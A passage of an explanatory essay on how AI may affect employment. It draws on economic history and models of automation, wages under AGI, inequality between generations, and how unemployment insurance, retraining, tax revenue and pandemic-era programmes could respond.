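These results for later generations are imprecise. The estimated effect on employment is close to zero, but the margin of error is so wide that Feigenbaum and Gross can only just rule out one fewer young woman in work for every operator's job lost. They found no fall in wages either, but wages could have risen or fallen by as much as 10% without showing up in their data. In the cities that suffered most in the Great Depression, young women's employment did fall after the switch. The recovery seems to have depended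 on other employers being able to hire.

A gradual switch might have spared many of the incumbents. AT&T lost up to 40% of its operators a year, and at that rate it could have cut their number by 80% in a little over three years without dismissing anyone. But the women over 25, who suffered most, were also the least likely to quit. Larger cities switched in stages, but Feigenbaum and Gross followed incumbents only in cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. Their results therefore can't show whether a gradual switch hurt incumbents less.

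Across the country, though, the change was slow. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930, 60% by 1940 and all of them only in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, write that the process took nearly a century after the technology was invented. Most cities' job markets were therefore undisturbed at any given time, and some displaced operators moved away to find work. The case shows that a healthy local economy can absorb the sudden loss of one entry-level occupation, but with lasting harm to the people who worked in it.

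### When slow change hurts for decades

Slow change can also leave workers behind for most of their lives. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared estimates of British output with an index of wages adjusted for prices. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, but real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in the 1840s.

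Allen argues that the new machines of the industrial revolution raised the demand for capital, so most of the gains went to profits. In this account, wages took two generations to catch up, once owners had reinvested enough of those profits to equip the workforce with the new technology.

Engels' pause is a poor example of the dangers of rapid automation, though it is often cited as one. Output per worker rose 46% in 60 years, or only about 0.6% a year, which is slow by modern American standards. Workers suffered because the gains took so long to reach them. The evidence is also disputed. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates faster wage growth for the period, and population growth and the wars with France, which had little to do with machines, may have held wages down.

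The automation of routine work since the 1980s was gradual too. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) uses research by Guido Cortes showing that Americans who had routine jobs in 1985 had fallen 16% behind similar workers in other jobs by 2007. It also cites a study of American workers whose industries faced new competition from China. Over 16 years, the average worker in these industries lost half a year's income compared with workers in other industries. People who lose their place in a shrinking occupation seem to find it hard to move to a growing one, even over 20 years.

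### Would slowing adoption make people better off?

Lehr and Restrepo built a model to find out whether a slower transition would have been better for these workers. It makes these assumptions:

- All workers are equally able at the start, and earn the same in every occupation.
- A new technology can replace workers in some occupations, and its cost falls over time.
- Workers leave those occupations at a steady rate, because it takes time to find another job or learn new skills.
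- Nobody could insure against the technology before it came.
- The government can tax the technology, but cannot pay the affected workers directly.

In an affected occupation, the wage falls to the cost of using the machine. If A is the machine's productivity and τ is the tax rate on it, the wage is (1 + τ)/A. Suppose a machine can do a year's work for $40,000. Without a tax, employers won't pay a worker more than that. A 10% tax raises the cost of the machine, and so the wage, to $44,000.

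The tax helps most at the start, when most of the affected workers are still in the occupation. Using evidence on routine jobs, Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7% of these workers leave for other work each year, so about 76% would remain after ten years if nobody retired. The tax protects fewer workers as they leave or retire, so it should fall towards zero.

The best tax on automating routine jobs starts at 7 to 16%, depending on how easily workers can borrow and share risks. If workers can save, the best policy blocks the technology almost completely for four or five years, which gives them time to put money aside or find other work. Without a tax, automation makes the affected workers 1 to 3% worse off and everyone else about 8% better off. The tax makes the affected workers 2 to 4 percentage points better off, and everyone else 1 to 2 points worse off, than they would be without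 it.

That is an argument for slower adoption, but the same model also provides one against slower invention. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that if the technology had improved 50% more slowly and nobody had taxed it, average welfare would have been 0.42% lower. A tax and slower invention both protect wages for a while, but a tax raises money that the government can give back to households, and a small tax discourages only uses of the machine that were barely worthwhile. Slower invention makes every machine in use more expensive than it would have been, without raising any revenue.

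Campaigns for a pause mostly want companies to stop or slow the development of more capable AI. If jobs were the only concern, the model suggests it would be better to let development continue and tax the use of AI that replaces workers. But the model assumes a government willing to do this, and it leaves out the risks to safety and democracy that are many campaigners' main reasons for wanting a pause.

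Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, where the government itself chose the speed of change. It removed most of its trade barriers within two years of 1990, partly because ministers feared that opponents would stop a slower reform. Under the model's best policy, tariffs in 2000 would still have been a quarter of their original level. Colombia's speed would have made sense if about 20% of workers in the protected industries could move to other work each year, but the estimate is 3%. Any plan to introduce AI gradually also risks being stopped by opponents, because a government has to keep to it for years after announcing it.

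*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) makes a stronger case for delay than Lehr and Restrepo's model, in which a tax is worthwhile because it helps people who lose out. Beraja and Zorzi argue that firms automate too quickly even from the point of view of a government that does not care about inequality.

In Beraja and Zorzi's argument, displaced workers need time to move to another occupation and can't borrow much while they do so. Suppose automation costs a worker $10,000 this year and raises their pay by a total of $12,000 later on. A worker who can borrow at low interest may gain overall, but one who can't may have to give up a home or a training course. Beraja and Zorzi point out that firms look at profits and interest rates when they decide whether to automate, but ignore how workers' incomes fall just when those workers can't borrow.

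In a version of the model with realistic numbers, slowing automation to the best speed raises welfare by 4%. The gains remain important even if the government provides generous social insurance. This result is compatible with Lehr and Restrepo's 0.42% loss because their figure is for slower improvement of the technology, while Beraja and Zorzi slow firms' adoption of it. Both numbers depend heavily on how hard it is to change jobs and to borrow, so they are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about its size.

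### How new generations carry the adjustment

Economies can also adjust slowly to a technology that arrives quickly. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the spread of new manufacturing methods in the United States after 1900 with the spread of information technology there after 1980. They measured how much each occupation depended on the industries that used the new technology, then followed employment and wages for about 40 years.

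After 1900, employment in the occupations that benefited grew quickly, and older and younger workers contributed about equally. After 1980, wages in the occupations that benefited rose fast, but employment in them only began to grow faster than elsewhere after 2000. All of that growth came from younger workers, because older ones did not move into these jobs.

Adão and colleagues explain the difference by how similar the new jobs were to the old ones. In 1900, many people already did tasks close to those that the growing factories needed. In 1980, the typical worker's tasks were much further from those of a scientist or manager who used computers. In their model, each new generation chooses which skills to acquire based on what those skills will pay in future. When older workers can't move into the growing occupations, wages there stay high, which attracts more young people to train for them.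 The economy then adjusts mainly as young workers replace older ones, which takes longer.

This wait reduces the benefit of the technology. When Adão and colleagues assumed that existing workers could move much more easily (raising the short-run response of labour supply to wages from 0 to 3), the welfare loss from slow adjustment fell by a third. So a government could reduce the harm by helping people change occupation, without changing the pace of the technology. In an earlier version of the paper, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, they also warn that judging such a technological change by its first years makes it look worse than it will turn out to be, because the young haven't yet had time to respond.

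This part of the theory fits AI poorly so far. It relies on young people learning the skills that a new technology makes valuable, and on employers hiring them to use those skills. Since 2022, young Americans have done worse in the jobs most exposed to AI.

### New work and income support

Many economists reply that technology has always created new work, so a delay would put off the new jobs as well as the losses. Feigenbaum and Gross's research on telephone operators offers some support. They found that most of the growth in secretarial jobs after a switch to automation came in industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. They suggest that some employers had already wanted such workers but could not compete with the telephone company for them. If so, automation helped create the new jobs by freeing people to do them.

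Others reply that sharing the gains would be better than postponing them. Lehr and Restrepo agree in principle: if a government could identify and compensate everyone who loses out, it would have no reason to tax the technology. In practice this is difficult. The main US programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade paid out less than one extra cent for every dollar of income they lost to Chinese competition.

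Help for everyone on a low income is easier to run, but in Lehr and Restrepo's model it reaches many people whom automation hasn't harmed and weakens the incentive to work, so they recommend only a small increase. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer reach a different answer in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* by asking what workers would choose. If workers could vote for a partial basic income, a regular payment to all of them, the best long-run policy would tax capital more heavily than labour to pay for it.

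Neither reply defeats the case for slower adoption. Income support can replace lost pay but not lost experience, and Beraja and Zorzi find that delay helps even when support is generous. Lehr and Restrepo consider general support a blunt tool because past automation harmed a fairly small group. If AI put most workers at risk, the difficulty of targeting support would matter less, because fewer payments would go to people who weren't at risk.

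### How AI could be different

AI affects many occupations at once, whereas telephone operating was a single occupation. Young women who could no longer become operators found work in offices and restaurants, but clerical work is now among the most exposed to AI. The most exposed two fifths of occupations accounted for 57% of young Americans' jobs in 2022, while operators made up 4% of young working women in 1920. Most of the exposed jobs still exist, but if several large occupations stopped hiring at the same time, people turned away from one would have fewer others to try.

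AI also reaches every city at the same time. AT&T had to install equipment at each exchange, but a software company can give all its customers a better model overnight. Firms may still take years to reorganise around it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but a displaced worker could not escape by moving to a city AI had not reached.

Training may also be too slow. Someone who began a four-year computing degree in the autumn of 2022 chose it before ChatGPT was released and graduated in 2026, when agents were already writing much of the code. In Adão and colleagues' model, young people can foresee what their skills will be worth. But if AI's abilities change a lot during a degree, students have to guess, and those who guess wrong may end up as badly placed as the older workers they were supposed to replace.

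Other differences make AI look less dangerous. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that local operators disappeared more abruptly than most occupations at risk today are likely to. Dial telephones did all of an operator's main task, while AI usually does only part of a job. Employers could manage much of a more gradual decline without dismissals, though beginners would find fewer openings while it lasted.

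## Would superintelligence leave people any paid work?

Superintelligence would probably leave people some paid work, but economic theory doesn't guarantee that the work would pay enough to live on. Employment figures from 2026 can't settle the question because they come from an economy in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. In that economy, a worker who loses one task can usually move to another, but superintelligence would leave far fewer tasks to move to.

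Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but that history may be a poor guide to the effects of superintelligence. Barnett (2025) acknowledges the rise in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but argues that this time could be different. In a talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it has done so only because human labour was what limited production.

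Economists therefore use models to work out which assumptions lead to which results, though they can't tell from the models what will happen. Most of these models are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence because it only has to match people, but it usually covers physical as well as cognitive work.

### Why past automation did not end work

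The task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treats production as a set of tasks that people or machines can do. Automation then has three effects:

1. **Displacement.** Machines take over some of the tasks that people did.
2. **Productivity.** Output becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks.
3. **New tasks.** People start doing work that did not exist before.

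Suppose a firm's 100 accountants spend half their time entering data. Software that does the data entry leaves enough work for 50 of them. If lower prices then lead customers to order 60% more accounting work, the firm needs 80. If it also starts selling fraud checks that used to cost too much, it may need all 100 again.

Optimists think the third effect corrects for the first. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that when automation leaves workers with fewer valuable things to do, they become cheap to hire, so inventors can profit from finding new uses for them. It says such forces have kept labour's share of income, the part of all income that people receive as pay, steady for more than 200 years. That share is about 60%, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation between the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell.

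The correction depends on people being better than machines at the new tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs only recombine small tasks that people could already do. Prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, was new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. An AI that can do each of these tasks can do the job as soon as the job exists. The accounting firm would still sell fraud checks, but it would buy computing to do them instead of hiring accountants.

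### Why pay would follow the cost of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens to wages in such a world. He divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing unless bottleneck work also expands or becomes ever more valuable. His examples include food and energy production, science, and national security. Supplementary work, such as the arts, hospitality, and judging court cases, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it.

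The argument runs as follows:

1. AGI makes it possible to do any work with enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing.
2. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, their limited numbers would hold back everything else, and the price of that work would soar. It would then pay to automate it.
3. Once computers can do all the bottleneck work, more computing is enough to produce more output. The economy no longer needs more people, or more skilled people, in order to grow.
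4. An employer then values a worker by the computing that the worker saves.

Suppose a tutor earns $30 an hour and AI can give an equally good one-hour lesson for $2 of computing. Customers won't pay the tutor more than $2, and if the tutor asks for less, they will choose the tutor over the AI and bid the price back up. The wage settles at about $2 an hour, or $4,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. If the computing and machinery needed to repair roofs cost $12 an hour, a tutor who can also repair roofs will do that instead and earn up to $12 an hour.

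The tutor's wage would not stay at $2 either. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. One more year at that rate would cut the wage to 15 cents. In Restrepo's model the fall eventually stops, because each task needs a minimum amount of computing and computing always has other uses. Wages therefore stay above zero, but the theory doesn't determine how far above.

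This limit also applies to supplementary work. People may keep doing it, but only while they charge less than the computing needed to replace them would cost. If live musicians became too expensive, it would be cheaper to replace them too.

Labour's share of income shrinks as computers supply more of the work, even if no wage falls. If the world's workers are together worth 100 units of computing and computers supply another 50, workers receive two thirds of the income. When computers supply 900 units, workers receive a tenth, and at 9,900 units a hundredth, although each worker earns the same as before.

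Restrepo also reaches a more optimistic result. If labour and computing are the only scarce inputs, total wages will buy at least as much after AGI as before it. Workers could always withdraw as a group to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so the rest of the economy must pay them at least as much to stay. Some individuals, like the tutor, can still lose a great deal, as long as others gain or goods become much cheaper.

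The result no longer holds if production also needs land or energy, because people in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for them. Restrepo thinks the possible loss is limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Barnett is less confident and thinks wages could fall below what a person needs to survive. This disagreement matters more for living standards than the shrinking share.

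### How wages might move on the way there

To study the transition, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they require and assume that AI takes over the least demanding first. Early automation raises wages because people with better tools produce more in their remaining tasks. Later automation lowers wages because more people compete for fewer tasks. Investment pushes wages back up because workers are worth more when they have more machines to work with. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and Korinek and Suh simulate this in four scenarios.

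| Scenario | Speed of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise for ever, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, the rest slowly | Collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |

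In the two AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year, but with the numbers Korinek and Suh use, wages end up at a little over a third of their starting level and stay there.

In the first few years, the baseline AGI scenario looks much like business as usual, with rising output and slightly rising wages, so a good labour market today is compatible with both. The scenarios differ in whether some human tasks will always be too hard for AI. Korinek and Suh point out that the human brain has finite computing power, which is a reason to doubt that any will.

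The hopeful "business as usual" scenario is also fragile. If the model includes a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of all income, wages in this scenario peak after about ten years and later fall, even though people never run out of tasks. Society could choose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible. Slowing automation would help workers too, but society would give up a growing part of its output.

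Forecasts for this decade predict smaller changes. In the most extreme case of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, AI raises GDP by 32% by 2030 and leaves wages in cognitive occupations 11.5% lower than they would be without it, while other wages grow faster. That would hurt office workers, but it is far less severe than the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

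Economists often answer fears of full automation with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. An hour of computing that costs $40 might produce 20 lessons or 100 pages of translation. In an hour, a person can give one lesson or translate one page. AI is far better at both, but its lead is smaller in teaching. If the person teaches, the computing that would have produced that lesson can translate five pages instead. So it is worth hiring the person to teach.

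Specialising brings a gain as long as AI's lead over people is bigger in some tasks than in others. For a person's work to have a price, computing must also be scarce. If some computing sat idle, a person who took over a task from AI would free no computing that anyone wanted. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, compares people under these conditions to Italians, who earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would alone.

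But the principle only determines which work people should do, and the lesson is still worth just $2. The person earns more than the 40 cents they would get for translating a page, but that may not help someone who needs $30 an hour to pay rent. An employer also has to provide supervision and office space, and if these cost more than $2 an hour, nobody will hire the person. Any minimum wage above $2 would make the job illegal, leaving the person unemployed instead of poorly paid.

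*On comparative advantage and AGI* compares human workers to horses. People still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. Similarly, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

Comparative advantage does not reserve whole fields for people. Restrepo explains that when one of two trading partners is very large, it produces both goods and its costs set their prices. AGI would be the large partner. If it left any bottleneck work entirely to people, that work would limit growth in the rest of the economy.

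### Could computing, energy or robots run short?

Scarce computing power protects wages because it makes replacing workers with AI expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models at once. Each agent could work 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee, so together they could do the hours of some 140 to 720 million workers, still a minority of the world's workforce. But the same chips could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, so this protection may not last long.

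Restrepo shows that the kind of scarcity also affects how suddenly workers would feel the change. If computing power is the limit, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move. If computing power is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once. When AI takes over the last task a group of workers can do, their pay drops suddenly because they have no other work to move to.

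Physical work may last longer than office work because tasks such as walking over rough ground are harder for computers than arithmetic, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this pattern to Restrepo's theory and finds that people can keep doing essential physical tasks for a long time if automating them would need enough computing power relative to the supply. Labour's share of income then stays above zero while the economy grows. This can last indefinitely if the supply of computing power has a ceiling. Carers and electricians would benefit much more than office workers, unless office workers retrained and competed with them.

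A shortage of energy would raise the cost of running AI, and so raise the most that an employer would pay a person for the same work. But people also need energy, for heating, transport and food, and they would be bidding against data centres for it.

### Would people still pay for people?

Even if AI could do everything, customers might prefer a human. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects jobs to move to a "relational sector" where the person is part of what the customer buys, such as teaching, therapy, hospitality and crafts. He compares this to the decline of farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the rest of their income on other things.

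Two kinds of evidence support Imas. American households in the top fifth by income spend about 4.3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth, but the gap is much larger for things like restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment with art prints, bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for an AI-made one. Imas suggests that people never see AI work as truly unique, because a machine could always make another.

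Trammell takes the idea seriously but expects it only to slow the fall in labour's share. He notes that new products have always drawn spending away from old favourites. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and tents and would spend nearly all their extra income on singers. But inventors came up with cars and smartphones, and wages in arts, entertainment and recreation now make up less than 0.6% of American GDP. A superintelligent inventor could presumably create new products faster. People's time is also limited, so even a human performer who works for free has to compete with whatever entertainment AI can create.

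Both economists cite research by Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger part of their budget on goods that take a lot of labour. But labour's share of income has fallen as the country has grown richer, because new technology created more uses for capital. In an exchange with Imas, Trammell adds that the spending of today's rich is weak evidence about a richer future, since they can only buy what already exists. Imas claims only that labour's share won't fall to zero.

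Customers may also want a person to be responsible. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the main limit on growth will be the cost of having people check AI's work. Firms that skip the checks could fill the economy with output that looks useful but isn't. The need for checking would keep human judgement valuable for as long as people can tell good work from bad, which gets harder as AI surpasses them. Checking is also mostly work for experts, so it would be a poor source of first jobs.

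### Why the young have more to lose

Most people save part of their pay while they work and put it into capital, meaning shares, buildings, machines and other assets that bring in income. They live partly on those savings when they are old. If wages collapse and the returns on capital rise, the people hurt most are those who haven't yet had time to build up savings.

Suppose a 22-year-old with no savings and a 60-year-old with $400,000 in shares both expect to earn $50,000 a year, the younger for another 45 years and the older for another five. If their pay instead falls to $4,000 a year, like the tutor's, the younger one loses about $2.07 million and the older one $230,000. Higher dividends might cover the older person's loss, but the younger one has no shares. Older people can also expect a public pension, as long as governments can still pay for it.

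Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that robots able to replace workers would end the usual way each generation catches up with the last. So far, capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its returns fell and wages rose. The young could then save from their wages and buy capital of their own. If robots can do the work, accumulating capital no longer lowers its returns or raises wages. Who is rich then depends largely on inheritance, and unless parents hand over wealth sooner, people would be many times richer in old age than for most of their lives.

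The danger depends on wealth as well as age, because most older people own little of the relevant capital. Trammell and Patel report that the wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares held by households, and the bottom half own 1%. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares. The poorer half have about half of their wealth in housing, and AI does not make a cheap house more productive. A graduate with rich parents may be in no danger, while a 60-year-old who rents and has no savings is in much the same position as a new graduate, but needs wages for fewer years.

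Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, disputes both the forecast and the remedy. Labour's share can reach zero only if people have no comparative advantage in anything, or if investment in more machines stays profitable for ever. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps replacing it. If it loses 30% a year and savers want a 3% return on top, each new machine must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks it more plausible that capital's share rises to perhaps 70% and stops. While people still work, he argues, a tax on capital would lower their wages by reducing investment.

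His objection to the forecast is a good reason not to treat a fall in labour's share to zero as inevitable, but young workers could still fall behind in the world he describes. Suppose labour's share halves from 60% to 30% while the economy triples in size. Total wages rise by 50%, and income from capital more than quintuples. Young workers could buy more than their parents did at the same age, but their savings would buy a much smaller part of the economy.

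In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are more optimistic. They expect most people to be much better off even if wages collapse, because wages are not the only source of income. Anyone who already has investments has another source, but people with only their future labour to sell would need an inheritance or government transfers, and the transfers depend on voters still having the power to demand them.

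Young workers could lose out even if the collapse in wages is temporary. In Korinek and Suh's scenario of a burst of automation, wages start to grow again only around the ninth year, so someone who starts work at 22, just as the burst begins, would be 31 by then.

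## Can public institutions keep up?

Governments can act quickly when jobs disappear suddenly. In 2020 they got money to tens of millions of people within weeks. They have been much slower to repair the systems that support unemployed people in normal times, and in the United States those systems offer almost nothing to people who have never had a job. A slow loss of entry-level work could therefore continue for years without prompting much help.

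### The pacing argument

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) writes that in four years AI has gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He grants that governments are often slow for good reason, because they have grave powers, and that an early law can miss its target, since nobody yet knows what harm a technology will do. But he warns that by the time the harm is clear, it may be hard to control. For jobs, he wants policy to gain time by slowing losses and supporting the people affected.

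In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine everything that was new between 1925 and 2025 arriving in ten years. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. The speedup would be uneven, because people can't think or learn ten times faster and many institutions keep to fixed schedules. They compare this to living through the past century while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

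The thought experiment assumes AI that can replace human researchers, so it is a prediction, not a description of 2026. It also deals mainly with decisions nobody has faced before, such as how to control new weapons. Paying unemployed people is easier, because governments have done it for decades. Benefits offices also only have to keep up with job losses, which may lag years behind the technology if firms are slow to reorganise.

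### Whom unemployment insurance leaves out

American states run unemployment insurance jointly with the federal government and pay for it with payroll taxes on employers. It replaces part of a lost wage, usually for up to 26 weeks. Workers generally need about 12 months of earnings to qualify, according to *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*, a column from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth. The programme usually leaves out the self-employed, who numbered about 16.5 million in 2025, and almost everyone looking for a first job.

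People looking for their first job get no unemployment insurance because it replaces lost wages. If a state pays half of a worker's old wage, someone who earned $800 a week gets $400, but a new graduate has no old wage to replace and no former employer who paid into the programme. In 2024, about 1.2 million Americans went from high school into the labour market, and another 1.55 million finished an associate or bachelor's degree.

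This gap is serious because young people have lost ground in exposed jobs mainly because firms have cut hiring. Dismissing a 45-year-old usually triggers a benefit payment, while deciding not to hire a 22-year-old does not.

Many unemployed people who did have a job also go without benefits. The share of unemployed workers who receive them varies greatly between states and can be below 9%, according to *Boosting Economic Resilience*, a brief from the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers. Other countries may have even weaker safety nets. Only 52% of the world's people have any social protection, according to International Labour Organization figures cited in Anthropic's (2026) framework for economic policy.

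Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn’t*, points out that a bipartisan commission recommended fixing these faults in 1980 and another reached similar conclusions in 1996. After the pandemic, the Biden administration began improving the system, but Congress halved the funding for this work in 2023, and in 2025 the Trump administration took back some of the money states had already received.

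### Does retraining work?

Many of the bills introduced in Congress in 2026 would pay for training, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* reported in October. The best evidence on training comes from randomised trials, which offer places to some applicants by lottery and compare them with the rest. A trial of about 21,000 people in the main federal programme of the late 1980s found modest earnings gains for poor adults, but none for young people who had left school. Anthropic's framework calls the evidence on traditional government retraining mixed, and cites a large evaluation in which intensive career counselling and job-search help raised earnings modestly.

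Some programmes have done much better. They offer short courses designed with particular employers, in fields where those employers need workers. Such programmes raised earnings by more than 10% in several randomised trials reviewed by the economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues. But they screened applicants, so the results may not hold for everyone who loses a job. They also depend on vacancies. If a region has 1,000 openings for technicians, training 10,000 people would mostly make them compete with one another.

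Wage insurance may work better for older workers. It tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. If someone goes from $60,000 a year to $40,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year. Anthropic cites an American study in which wage insurance paid for itself by getting people back to work, which reduced spending on unemployment benefits and raised tax revenue, though Canadian and German studies were less encouraging. Wage insurance doesn't help people looking for a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure.

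All these measures depend on workers having other work to move to. Anthropic concedes that if AI could replace people across most of the economy, retraining and job matching might fail to restore full employment.

### How long education takes to respond

About two million Americans who finished high school in 2024 went on to college, and those on four-year courses will graduate in 2028. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that another year or two of continued progress would probably produce what he calls powerful AI. If he is right, these students will graduate around when it arrives, having chosen their subjects when AI could do far less.

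A university takes even longer to change what it teaches. If it approves a new four-year course in 2027 and admits students in 2028, the first graduates will leave in 2032, five years after approval. AI took only four years to go from hardly being able to code to writing most of the leading companies' code.

Programming is an extreme case, though, and demand for most skills has changed much less. A degree also prepares people for more than one occupation. A university that reacted to every forecast might close a course just before demand recovered.

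### Can governments still raise the money?

In fiscal year 2025, payroll taxes brought in roughly $1.7 trillion, about a third of US federal revenue. Individual income taxes brought in about half, mostly from pay but partly from investments. If AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, the government will lose revenue, because it taxes income from work more heavily than income from capital.

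Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $60,000 with AI that costs $20,000. The employee and the firm together paid about $9,200 in payroll taxes, and the employee paid about $5,000 in federal income tax. The firm's profit rises by about $44,600, on which it owes 21%, or about $9,400. The government therefore collects about a third less than before, and may also have to pay benefits to the former employee. The government gains overall if the employee finds a similar job or the AI company pays enough tax.

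Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much taxable pay shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60% of income, the maximum tax revenue is 46% of GDP. If workers' share falls to 30%, the maximum falls to 26%. No government taxes at these limits, but they show how quickly a government's capacity to raise revenue could shrink.

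But a smaller share doesn't have to mean less money. If the economy tripled while workers' share of income halved, 26% of the new GDP would be worth more than 46% of the old one. The danger to public budgets is greatest if AI removes many jobs without producing much growth.

Irwin and colleagues suggest taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, which AI companies use to bill customers. A 10% tax on $1 of tokens would raise 10 cents. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a country without data centres would still get revenue. The cloud company that runs the model would check the bills in up to three stages:

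1. It compares the AI company's reported tokens with outside evidence of how much customers used.
2. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of similar models.
3. If that also fails, auditors examine how the model works inside.

Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a subject for research and discuss several objections: it could discourage innovation, countries that dominate AI could block it, and a tax on computing power might work better. They also have no solution yet for firms that run a model on their own computers and so buy no tokens.

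A bigger weakness is that they would tax only final consumption and exempt sales from one business to another. This avoids taxing the same product several times, but it would also exempt a company's purchase of AI agents to replace its accountants. The tax would therefore do little to discourage companies from replacing workers. It would also need an enormous base to replace lost payroll taxes. At 10%, raising $1.7 trillion a year would require $17 trillion of taxable sales.

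### How fast governments moved in 2020

The pandemic is the best evidence that governments can react in time. Britain announced a furlough scheme on 20 March 2020, three days before its first lockdown, and employers could apply from 20 April. The scheme paid up to 80% of wages, capped at £2,500 a month, for staff whom employers kept on but had no work for. By October the tax authority had made 6.6 million payments, 99% of them within six working days.

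The UK's pandemic furlough scheme cost £70 billion and supported 11.7 million jobs. HM Treasury and HMRC's *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation* (2023) estimates that it kept about four million people in work and that its benefits were four times its costs. The government was evaluating its own policy, although outside economists reviewed the evaluation. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, was also fairly positive. Its *Delivery of employment support schemes in response to the Covid-19 pandemic* (2022) notes that unemployment peaked at just over 5%, half of what the official forecaster had predicted.

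Claims rose even more suddenly in the United States, where new applications for unemployment benefits jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million. In March 2020 Congress created programmes that covered people outside the normal system, made benefits last longer and added $600 a week. In all, 53 million people received $850 billion, or about $16,000 each.

Many things went wrong:

- **Delays.** Nearly every state's computer system crashed in April 2020, according to Evermore.
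- **Interruptions.** Congress let the $600 supplement expire in July. President Trump's replacement ran out of money on 5 September, before even half the states had got it running. In December the president signed an extension hours before benefits would have lapsed for millions of people, and payments still paused while states reprogrammed their systems.
- **Fraud.** GAO's *Unemployment Insurance*, a report by Congress's auditors, puts American fraud at $100 to 135 billion, or 11 to 15% of payments. The Labor Department thinks this is too high. In Britain, error and fraud took about 5% of furlough spending, or £3.5 billion.
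- **Poor targeting.** A separate British scheme for the self-employed paid £3.5 billion in its first three rounds to people whose turnover had risen anyway.
- **Gaps.** That scheme also left out an estimated 1.8 million self-employed people.

Britain could pay quickly, and with less fraud, partly because employers already reported every wage payment to the tax authority. Officials considered covering more of the self-employed, but ministers refused because nobody could check the claims. The United States covered people without the usual records, and criminals exploited this. People looking for a first job have no wage records either, so a government that wanted to support them would face the same choice between leaving them out and risking fraud.

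### Would a slow loss get the same response?

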